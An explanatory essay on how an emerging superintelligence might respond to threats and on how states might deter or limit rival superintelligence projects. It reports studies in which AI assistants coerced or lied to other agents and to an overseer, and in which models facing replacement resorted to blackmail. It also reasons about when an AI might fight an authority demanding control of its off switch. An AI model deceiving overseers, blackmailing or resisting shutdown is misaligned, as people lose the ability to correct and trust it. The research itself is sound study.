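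Under evidential decision theory, the best response to a threat is different before and after the threat arrives. Suppose the newcomer must choose its answer before it knows whether anyone will threaten it. The authority predicts that answer correctly 90 percent of the time and makes a committed threat only if it expects the newcomer to comply. Deciding to refuse leaves a 10 percent chance of a threat and an expected loss of 1. Deciding to comply leaves a 90 percent chance and an expected loss of 2.7. The newcomer therefore refuses, and would do so whenever the authority's accuracy was above about 77 percent. Once the threat has arrived, refusing is no longer evidence that the newcomer has avoided it, so the newcomer complies.

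The newcomer might still refuse if it expects many more threats, or if it cares about other newcomers that reason as it does, because its refusal would be evidence that later threats won't come and that the others will refuse too. But this evidence may be weaker than it seems. According to an argument known as the tickle defence, a choice stops being evidence about someone else's judgement once the chooser knows the trait that the judgement was based on. DiGiovanni applies this argument to everyday cases, such as a person whose expression reveals how trustworthy they are. If the authority based its prediction on the newcomer's source code, and the newcomer has read the same code and knows its own inclination, it may learn nothing new from its decision. It would then act as a causal decision theorist does.

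If an updateless newcomer thinks r is below 0.3, its policy is to refuse, and it follows that policy even if the threat comes and it loses 10 by refusing.

By the same reasoning, the newcomer should accept good offers. Suppose the authority would send it a reactor design in return for closing the computing centres. The design is worth 5 to the newcomer, and sending it leaves the authority worse off by 1. Counting the effects of the closure, both gain 2. An authority that expected a refusal wouldn't make the offer, so the newcomer gains 2 from a policy of accepting and nothing from a policy of refusing.

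Many philosophers find this way of choosing hard to accept. A referee who reviewed a paper on a close relative of updateless decision theory for a philosophy journal thinks the paper's account is wrong (*On Functional Decision Theory*). In the threat game, a newcomer that chooses this way and faces a committed authority gives up 10 when it could have given up 3, for the sake of a possibility it already knows did not come true.

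The newcomer can reduce that loss a little. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, an online essay, recommends giving in at random, just rarely enough that making threats isn't worthwhile. The idea comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who applied it to dividing a sum of money. If one player proposes to keep 6 dollars out of 10, the other accepts with a probability slightly below five-sixths. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5 dollars, which is worse than offering an even split. In the threat game, the newcomer can give in just under a quarter of the time. It then loses 8.25 on average, instead of 10, when a committed threat comes anyway, and the policy beats complying as long as r is below about 0.36.

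The policy works less well if the other side can make a second offer. A commenter on the essay points out that a player could demand 9 of the 10 dollars, succeed about half the time, and settle for 5 otherwise, averaging 7. The essay's defenders answer that one should turn down such a player's first offers, or refuse to consider later unfair ones. Another commenter replies that people also improve their offers for honest reasons, such as new information, and that a rule against reopening talks would prevent good deals.

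### What counts as a threat?

A newcomer that refuses threats and accepts offers must be able to tell them apart. The difference depends on how the newcomer would have fared if the other party had never tried to influence it, and the two sides can disagree about that. Suppose an older civilisation has warned its neighbour of approaching comets for a thousand years, and now says it will stop unless the neighbour closes its computing centres. This is a threat compared with last year, when the warnings came without conditions, but an offer of further help compared with a history in which the two never had any dealings. The neighbour has reason to insist on the first baseline, and the older civilisation on the second.

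Commenters on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* discuss how to tell threats from other warnings. One says that anybody who ignores threats will fare badly when told "pay your mortgage or we'll repossess your house". This commenter counts a statement as a threat only if carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off than never having made it. A bank that repossesses a house gets its money back, so it is only announcing what it would do anyway. A reply applies the test to rent. A landlord who evicts a tenant to let the flat to someone else isn't making a threat, so even an agent that never gives in to threats pays its rent.

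Criminal punishment is harder to classify. If its only purpose is to deter, it is a threat, and one side of the discussion accepts that it wouldn't work on smarter agents. Another commenter objects that the state has an interest in punishing anyway, as an example to others, so a smart individual should still take the prospect of punishment seriously.

Enforcement in self-defence is not a threat by the bank's test. Suppose the authority still loses 1 by destroying the newcomer's computing centres, but gains 2 because doing so removes a danger. It would attack any newcomer that kept its centres, even if it had given no warning. Refusing to comply would not deter the attack, so even an updateless newcomer complies and is better off for having been warned, since it loses 3 instead of 10. The declining authority in the bargaining example was in a similar position, since it preferred war now to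 anything the newcomer could credibly promise.

Enforcement can also be partly defensive. If the authority announces damage of 10 but would do 4 of that anyway to protect itself, only the other 6 is a threat. A newcomer that would lose 3 by complying still does better to comply, since refusing would lose it at least 4. If self-defence would do only 2 damage, an updateless newcomer might refuse and accept that loss, expecting that an authority that foresaw the refusal would not commit to doing more damage.

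An authority that knows how such a newcomer reasons has a motive to present every threat as self-defence. It could even make the claim true by building an enforcer that wants to destroy computing centres as an end in itself. The discussion of the essay compares this to a bully turning himself into a boulder, because anyone would jump aside for a boulder rolling down a hill. The proposed answer is to jump aside for natural boulders but stand firm against those that somebody shaped to make people jump. The newcomer can apply this rule only if it knows how the enforcer got its goals, and a civilisation that first hears of its enforcer during takeoff would have few ways to find out.

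### Racing to commit

The advantage goes to whichever side commits first, the authority to punishing or the newcomer to refusing. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) compares this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, if the other driver sees it. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash.

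Kokotajlo describes agents that consider only the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how a situation came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. The first of two such agents to commit itself can therefore largely control the other.

An agent comes second if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, even if the other makes that commitment later. An agent therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other side. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) mentions the related risk of learning too much. Knowledge about distant civilisations might grow quickly after an intelligence explosion, and it could be wise to work out beforehand which parts are safe to learn.

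In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Both are standard formulas for a fair division, but they can give different answers. When the AIs meet many years later, each makes a demand that it considers fair but the other considers bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war.

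One objection is that an intelligent agent would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that the agent does want to think longer, but it also wants to influence others who may already be studying it, which pushes it to commit earlier than is wise. Another objection is that costly fights over threats are fairly rare among humans. But an AI, unlike a human, could make a lifelong commitment by altering its code, and some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. An AI may also doubt that it lives among powerful agents who would bully it if it looked weak, which would give it less reason to protect its reputation. Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

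*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes giving in at random, with a probability low enough that the threatener gains nothing by making the threat. In its game of chicken, a driver who keeps going straight while the other swerves gets 5, each loses 100 in a crash, and tossing a coin to decide who swerves is worth 2 to each. Against a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel, the essay recommends swerving 97 percent of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, slightly less than the 2 from the coin toss. If every driver knew that the others would respond this way, nobody would gain by throwing away the wheel.

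DiGiovanni objects that this only works if the other driver chooses a policy in response to yours. You fixed your policy without waiting for theirs, because waiting would have made you easy to exploit, and they may have reasoned the same way. Suppose each driver starts out 99 percent sure that the other will swerve. Committing is worth 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95 to each, more than the 2 from a coin toss, so both commit and they crash.

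Updateless decision theory doesn't prevent this. Each driver deliberately avoids basing its choice on the other's demand, so they are playing chicken blind, and they may not have started with the same beliefs. Even two agents with the same decision theory may model the problem differently or pay attention to different evidence. This is a serious worry for a newcomer and an authority from different stars, which may have dealt with quite different agents in the past. DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he thinks the usual arguments for expecting this are too confident.

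### Making a clash less harmful

If the two sides can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they might be able to make it less harmful by using surrogate goals. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what it really cares about. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 while working at CLR, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year.

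Suppose the newcomer in the threat game gives in half the time. The authority then expects to gain 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 from a committed threat, and the newcomer expects to lose 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 10 = 6.5. Now suppose the newcomer changes its preferences so that it minds the authority burning 1 unit of the authority's own resources as much as the real punishment. The authority can threaten to burn that unit instead. The newcomer still gives in half the time, so the authority still expects to gain 1. But when the newcomer refuses, the authority destroys only its own resources, so the newcomer's expected loss by its original preferences falls from 6.5 to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

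The authority has no reason yet to prefer the harmless threat, since both kinds are worth the same to it. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the agent could also become slightly less likely to give in to an ordinary threat.

In 2022, Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer described a wider class of such changes, which they called safe Pareto improvements. These changes to how the parties bargain leave every party at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with, and don't require the parties to agree on what is fair.

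*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) constructs another kind, called renegotiation, for agents that bargain through programs. For example, two AIs might each lock in a demand for 60 percent of some resource. Each adds a clause to its program that applies if the other has a similar clause and their demands clash. The program then proposes a settlement and carries it out if the two proposals match. The paper gives conditions under which agents would choose such programs and each would do at least as well as if it had conceded everything the other demanded. In this example, each AI would get at least 40 percent without lowering its original demand.

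A party might still decline to take part. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. If a clash no longer hurts the newcomer, it may give in less often. If it refused 80 percent of the time, a threat would be worth 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2 to the authority, which would rather have kept the old arrangement. The authority would therefore want proof that the newcomer gives in as often as it would have without the surrogate goal. This is hard to prove because it depends on how the newcomer would have behaved in circumstances that never arose.

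Timing could also rule out surrogate goals, which DiGiovanni thinks arguably work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. A well-meant safety rule could also prevent an AI from ever adopting a surrogate goal, if its developers forbid it to change its values without human approval and a war then kills the humans. Finding a suitable arrangement may be difficult too, since *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) shows that in some settings it is computationally hard to decide whether a safe Pareto improvement exists.

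Surrogate goals are also better suited to ordinary extortion than to enforcement in self-defence. When a punishment is meant only to hurt the newcomer, an outside authority can burn its own resources instead. But if the authority fears the newcomer's computing centres and wants to disable them, burning its own resources won't make it safer.

### What the newcomer wants

Two newcomers with the same decision theory can respond differently to the same threat because they want different things. Suppose a newcomer has 12 units of resources. If it complies, it keeps 9. If it refuses, it keeps 2 if the authority punishes it and 12 otherwise.

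| What the newcomer wants | It complies if the chance of punishment is |
|---|---|
| As many units as possible, each worth the same | above 30 percent |
| More units, with each doubling worth the same | above 16 percent |
| 9 units, with no use for more | above zero |
| 2 units, with no use for more | irrelevant, since it loses nothing either way |
| Only to survive, which takes 5 units | above zero |
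| Only to survive, which takes 10 units | 100 percent, when it is lost either way |

The newcomer in the second row is risk-averse. Dropping from 12 units to 2 would be a disaster for it, so it gives in to avoid even a modest chance of that. An authority that can see what the newcomer wants has more reason to threaten one that gives in easily. If the newcomer can choose its policy in advance, the percentages in the first two rows apply instead to r, the share of authorities that punish regardless of what they predict. A risk-averse newcomer should then choose a policy of refusal only if r is below 16 percent.

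A newcomer with a bounded goal is easy to deter if the punishment would affect something it needs. If it needs almost nothing, neither threats nor offers will influence it much. A newcomer that cares only about survival will give up a great deal to stay alive, but it will fight if complying would be fatal. It might therefore fight an authority that demands control of the off switch, but it would not fight one that demands a few computing centres.

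Forethought would also like AIs to be free of spite, meaning a desire to frustrate what others want. Spite makes threats less effective. If the newcomer values each unit that the authority loses at w units of its own, complying is worth −3 − 3w to it, because the authority gains 3. Refusing is worth −10 + w, because the authority loses 1 by punishing it. Once w is above 1.75, the newcomer would rather take the punishment.

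Moral principles can make a newcomer more or less likely to give in to a threat. A newcomer might need no threat to obey a rule against attacking its neighbours, because it thinks the rule is right, and it might refuse to obey a rule it thinks is wrong, however severe the punishment. It might also believe that nobody should reward extortion, and so act much like an updateless agent without needing updateless decision theory. However, an authority has more to threaten if the newcomer cares about others, because the newcomer might give in to save strangers whom a selfish one would ignore.

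The newcomer may be a civilisation whose factions bear different shares of the losses, rather than a single agent. Suppose the ruling faction owns all the computing centres and would suffer only a fifth of the punishment. It would lose 3 by closing the centres and 2 by refusing, so it refuses, although the civilisation as a whole loses 10. The authority could change this by aiming the punishment at the rulers, if it knows who they are. A faction with no computing centres would lose nothing by complying and would agree at once, but it might be unable to stop the owners from running theirs in secret.

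Internal division can also make a refusal more believable. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* mentions companies that answer complaints through customer-service staff who have no power to change the terms. Similarly, threatening an envoy who really can't agree to anything without a hostile parliament's consent achieves nothing, so the authority has to persuade or frighten the parliament.

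### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to measure how language models reason about such choices. Decision theorists call a problem Newcomb-like, after a well-known puzzle, if the agent's choice gives information about what similar agents or a predictor will do, as in the case of the neighbour and the plants. Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about these problems in 2024. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, created a larger collection, DTBench, which has 537 multiple-choice questions, most of them by Oesterheld, according to Epoch AI. Of these, 407 test ability and have objectively correct answers, while 130 ask about attitudes, such as which choice the model recommends in Newcomb's puzzle. A good score on the ability questions shows that a model can work out what each theory advises, but not which theory it follows.

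Training can shift a model's attitude towards decision theories. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an experiment in which Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, played prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. A common training method rewarded each attempt by how far it scored above or below its group's average. When the model reasons "my copy will do as I do" and cooperates, that attempt scores lower than one in the same group where it defects. The training therefore strengthens causal reasoning, even though the copies would all do better by cooperating. Afterwards, the model also viewed causal decision theory more favourably.

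If more realistic training has the same effect, a new superintelligence's response to a threat could depend on which games its developers happened to use in training. According to the same experiment's write-up, nobody has yet measured the effect in such settings. A superintelligence could also reconsider its decision theory, or commit in advance to refusing, as DiGiovanni describes.

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct test of how models respond to threats. In one experiment, two AI assistants had to agree on a meeting time for their users. The researchers told the first assistant to use coercion and gave it tools to penalize the second, which could see when the first used them. They ran each of 18 model pairings about 100 times. The first assistant got its preferred slot in 53.5 percent of runs when told to coerce the second, and in 2.7 percent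 when told to negotiate fairly.

But 44.7 percent of the runs with coercion ended without a meeting. That figure may be a little high, because these runs allowed fewer turns than the others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the target in most of the failures. Smith and colleagues found that threatening assistants tended to refuse the compromise slots that targets offered, which left both users worse off. With failed meetings scored as zero, coercion raised the first assistant's score in nine pairings and lowered it in seven. Lies worked better than threats, both here and when the target was an overseer deciding whether to approve requests.

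The researchers had told the threatening assistants to coerce, so unlike an authority that keeps quiet when it foresees a refusal, the assistants resembled one that threatens everyone. An agent that always refuses fares badly against that kind of authority. The willingness to threaten also varied a great deal. Two Claude models with the same instruction expressed a threat in only 21 of 4,461 runs across all the experiments. Since the assistants usually argued as well as threatened, it is hard to say how much the threats achieved. The models had a meeting slot at stake and could not rewrite themselves, so their position was very different from that of a newcomer facing an older civilisation.

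Smith and colleagues cite a forthcoming study by Julia Karbing and colleagues on how language models distinguish threats from offers. The study might show whether models make this distinction in the way the updateless argument requires.

In experiments on surrogate goals, the rate at which models gave in to threats reflected the wording of their instructions more than any settled policy. Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios in which somebody threatens the user, such as a firm that will spread rumours about a restaurant unless the owner pays. Each scenario had a matching version in which the threatener would burn its own money instead. In early trials some models never gave in, so the researchers rewrote the instructions until the answers varied. Even strong models often gave in just as readily to pointless threats, such as spending money on baking pineapple pizzas, until the researchers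 instructed them not to.

Telling a model to treat burned money like real harm worked poorly. A three-step method did much better. The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat, then translates it into the ordinary threat it stands for, and finally answers the translation in a fresh conversation, because a model that knew the threat was harmless might refuse more often. Training the model on examples matched its responses to surrogate and ordinary threats about equally well but had more side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios where money might burn for reasons unrelated to threats, training changed the model's choices by about 9 percent, compared with at most 5 percent for the three-step method.

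The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are several generations old. The method also runs in code outside the model, which the model can't alter. A newcomer that could rewrite itself would have to assure an authority in some other way that it would keep the surrogate goal.

Some models have answered a threat with a threat. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) discusses 2025 tests by Lynch and colleagues, in which models that learned they would be replaced turned to blackmail, sometimes even when the replacement shared their goals. The paper suggests that these models comply to avoid threats and switch to coercion when complying can't save them. This is only one interpretation, but it agrees with the last row of the table, where a newcomer that can't survive compliance has no reason to comply. Claude Opus 4 also blackmailed significantly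 more often when its written reasoning indicated that it believed the situation was real. An authority that used trial threats to learn a newcomer's policy would have to allow for the newcomer responding differently to threats it believed were real.

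## Could states on Earth compel a rival that is building superintelligence?

Rival states already have weapons that could reach the computers used for an emerging superintelligence. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that the threat of sabotage could keep states from racing to superintelligence. The three call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers don't attack each other because each could retaliate.

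### Deterrence by sabotage

If only one state had superhuman AI scientists, it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even disarm its nuclear rivals. Promises of peaceful use wouldn't reassure those rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect powerful states to see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their existence, and to threaten to wreck the project before it succeeds.

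The proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. This would widen the leader's advantage, but it could also leave nobody in control of the result, so even the leader's allies would have reason to object.

*Against racing to AGI* describes a threatened response that escalates from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical attacks on the data centres. Each step is supposed to show that the saboteur is willing to take the next one. States would explain the steps to each other in advance and tie each one to a particular danger.

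Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would work because advanced AI is vulnerable. It needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. A powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself against all this, but only by using time and money it needs for the race.

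Unlike mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on attacking first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The saboteur doesn't need weapons that can survive an attack, and the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states have agreements they can verify.

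Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, call these threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotaging a rival's bid for dominance is self-defence, because the bid itself is the aggression. The distinction affects more than who is to blame, since a policy of refusing to give in to threats gives no protection against an attack made in self-defence.

### Would the threat change anyone's mind?

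David Abecassis of MIRI and the RAND researchers point out that the threat of sabotage may not persuade a state to halt its project. The state loses the project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope that nobody attacks.

The owner would have more reason to comply with a narrower demand. If it only had to give up fully autonomous research, it would lose 30, while sabotage would still destroy the whole 100, so it would do better to comply once the chance of sabotage was above 30 percent. This fits the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, who want to tie threats to the riskiest methods to steer a rival towards safer ones. They add that even a rival that can't be deterred would have to divert resources into protecting itself, which would reveal its intentions.

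The other question is whether the saboteur would go through with it. Let D be the saboteur's loss if the rival comes to dominate it, p the chance of that without sabotage, and s the share of the danger that sabotage would remove. Sabotage is worthwhile if spD is greater than the expected loss from carrying it out, including the risk of war. If D is 100, p is 0.5 and s is 0.6, sabotage prevents an expected loss of 30. If the loss from a war would also be 100, the saboteur should attack only if it thinks the chance of starting one is below 30 percent. If the rival has spare data centres and s falls to 0.2, the limit is 10 percent.

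Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that China would risk sabotaging American AI. America declared in its 2018 nuclear posture review that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would probably be a greater provocation. China's leaders might prefer a chance of being dominated to a chance of nuclear war. They might also be too unsure that superintelligence was close, or would be decisive, to act in time.

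America could also try to deter sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy of promising massive retaliation, hardening the data centres and hiding the project's progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules. The strategy would create a commitment race, with one state committed to sabotage and the other to retaliation.

Hardening also removes a rival's milder options. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states to avoid the kinds of hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. They concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models. They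 think the race to superintelligence creates this danger and that MAIM would reduce it.

### Would rivals see it coming in time?

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI research can move towards full autonomy in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, suggests that the early stages of self-reinforcing progress may already be visible, since coding agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering. Those agents do not yet improve AI without any human help, but a rival could find it hard to tell exactly when they begin to.

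Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, without saying what would count, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. But if that vague threat protects power stations, it may also deter a saboteur from attacking data centres.

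Finding the data centres is the easier part. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite pictures as one of several ways to check compliance with an AI agreement. The research group Epoch AI maps American data centres this way. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, it said that a site's true cooling capacity could be double or half its estimate, and that it could miss many sites using less than 100 megawatts. A 100-megawatt site could run about 70,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, since each needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment.

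It is harder to tell what the chips are doing. A data centre that switched from serving customers to automated research might look the same in satellite images. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that states can't count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Two rival states could each conclude that they were ahead and expect to win a war. States would need inspectors or spies to get the information that satellites can't provide.

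Abecassis thinks a recursion might reach superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years. If the fast estimate is right, states would have to draw the line earlier, when the project looks less alarming and an attack is harder to justify. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that all of this assumes there is some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt before it leads to AI smarter than humans.

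AI research may soon be fully automated. In July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for this in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In November, his group, the AI Futures Project, said in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

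### Does nuclear deterrence limit the winner?

If rivals fail to stop the project, they still have their nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that a superintelligence could make these useless by finding submarines and mobile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. Hendrycks and Khoja are less concerned about any particular weapon than about how quickly the leader could field one surprise after another.

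According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Fearon, whose model of preventive war appeared earlier, thinks rivals could thwart such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Wildeford and Delaney also expect that states could protect their nuclear forces well enough to keep a credible second strike, the ability to retaliate after being attacked. A rival might also steal the leading AI, or be only months behind with its own.

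A missile defence would have to be extremely reliable. Suppose a state can still launch 300 warheads, and the defence has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. Its chance of stopping all of them is only about 5 percent. That rises to 74 percent if the chance per warhead is 99.9 percent, and to 97 percent if it is 99.99 percent. The defender would have to trust these figures without having tested the system in a real war. A superintelligence could improve its odds by destroying or disabling most of the warheads before launch, so the argument depends largely on whether it could find them.

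*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows in a model what would change if retaliation became impossible. In a nuclear standoff, striking first pays only if the prize is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π,

where I is the cost of the strike, π is the chance that it disarms the enemy, and D is the damage if it doesn't. With I at 10, D at 100 and π at 0.1, the prize must be worth more than 1,000. Doubling the damage raises this to 1,900, so the horror of nuclear war itself holds states back. In the model's race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loser has no second strike because the winner dominates it completely. Waiting doesn't make a global catastrophe less likely either, so fear of one gives neither side a reason to wait. If Fearon is right, the model's central assumption fails and the loser can still do terrible harm.

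Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that rivals would have less need to stop a state from building superintelligence if they could still deter it afterward, because it would not have a decisive advantage. Otherwise, they would have to act beforehand. They might choose a limited conventional or cyber attack because it seemed less likely to provoke nuclear retaliation, and this lower perceived risk could make an attack more likely. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, even an unfounded fear of losing their deterrent could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

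A surviving nuclear force would protect its owner from conquest, but it would be much less useful for imposing rules. A state might credibly threaten to destroy a rival's cities, and lose its own, to avoid being conquered, but the same threat would be hard to believe if it were made to demand inspections. The rival could also grow far richer and gain influence over other countries without doing anything that another state would start a nuclear war to stop.

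### A race that nobody wants to win?

Katzke and Futerman think states could avoid these confrontations by agreeing not to build superintelligence. Racing to build it could lead to war, an AI that nobody controls, or a small group using the AI to take over its own country. They therefore model the choice as a trust dilemma, where each state prefers to hold back as long as the other does too, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma.

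| | State B restrains itself | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A restrains itself | 10 for each | 0 for A, 2 for B |
| State A races | 2 for A, 0 for B | 1 for each |

If A believes that B will restrain itself with probability x, restraint is worth 10x to A and racing is worth 2x + (1 − x). Restraint is better if x is above one-ninth, about 11 percent. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, A would have to be more than 50 percent sure. Katzke and Futerman conclude that even verification that is far from perfect could make cooperation possible. They also expect little need for enforcement, since the prospect of a war could deter leaders from racing once they understood the danger.

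The result depends on the low value they give to racing alone. In another of their examples, America is on the verge of superintelligence and 90 percent sure that it could control it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own. America then goes ahead, because a 10 percent risk is better than a 20 percent one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one. So the inspections must be very good if governments are confident in their own engineers.

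Inspections can reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. States need enough access to catch cheating, but not so much that it endangers the country being inspected. Control is easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and is not integrated into the economy. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, unlike AI in general. Their argument is less convincing if companies train their most advanced models in the same data centres that serve their customers.

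### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's governance team is less willing to rely on good sense. In November 2025 it published a complete draft treaty, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains and defends. Under the treaty, America and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers could show that it was safe.

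The treaty's main limit is on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times that many operations.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At half their usual top speed, 16 of these chips perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach the monitored level in about two weeks but would need about four years to reach the banned one, so a cheat who didn't want to wait that long would have to gather many more chips.

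Better algorithms would undermine this limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run 243 times smaller could produce an equally capable model after five years. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes cheating easier to hide. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think compliance could be checked because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

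Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would have continuous access to monitored sites until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitoring into the chips. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods. America and China could also run their own checks on each other.

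Countries that joined would get security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. The coalition would deny non-members AI chips and chipmaking machines, and could impose sanctions on them. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members could escalate to other ways of disrupting that work. Scher and colleagues want every country included because a pause by America alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by America and China alone might gain a couple of years.

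The treaty is therefore only partly an alternative to MAIM, since sabotage could still be the last resort against a determined cheat. But the treaty would set the limit earlier and let everybody see who was near it. Sabotage would also be easier to justify because the members had agreed to the rule beforehand. The hard case is a violation by America or China, since the other would face the same risk of war as under MAIM.

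The treaty would also leave the world's chips in place, so a country that withdrew might be able to build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and their factories could force it to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but the world would lose the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues also warn that once an AI can do much of AI research, limits on training are no longer enough, and governments would also have to control how people used it.

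### A delay until 2040

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, proposes a similar coalition but would let AI development continue. It calls for a "verified slowdown" by America and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. The two countries would allow steady progress through the early 2030s, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the best human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs would then work on making a superintelligence safe, and it would arrive in about 2040.

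The two governments would inspect each other's data centres, and companies would publish the activity logs of their research clusters in real time. This would avoid the problem with monthly inspections, which leave everyone free to cheat between visits. Rival companies would also have a motive to expose anything dangerous.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive lead. In support, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if a small secret cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the giant public data centres could do it in a few months. Anyone who fears the secret cluster should therefore be more worried about the present race. This is a good argument for a deal, but it doesn't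 show that the secret cluster would be safe once the public projects had slowed down.

The delay is limited partly because such deals tend to collapse. The last nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia expired in 2026, three years after Russia suspended its participation, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving until cheats needed only a few hidden machines.

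The plan provides for "mutually assured compute destruction" if the deal breaks down. American and Chinese chips would each need a regular code from the other country to keep working. Each country might also build its new data centres abroad, where the other could seize or destroy them with less risk of a world war. America's might be in Mongolia, for example, and China's in Canada.

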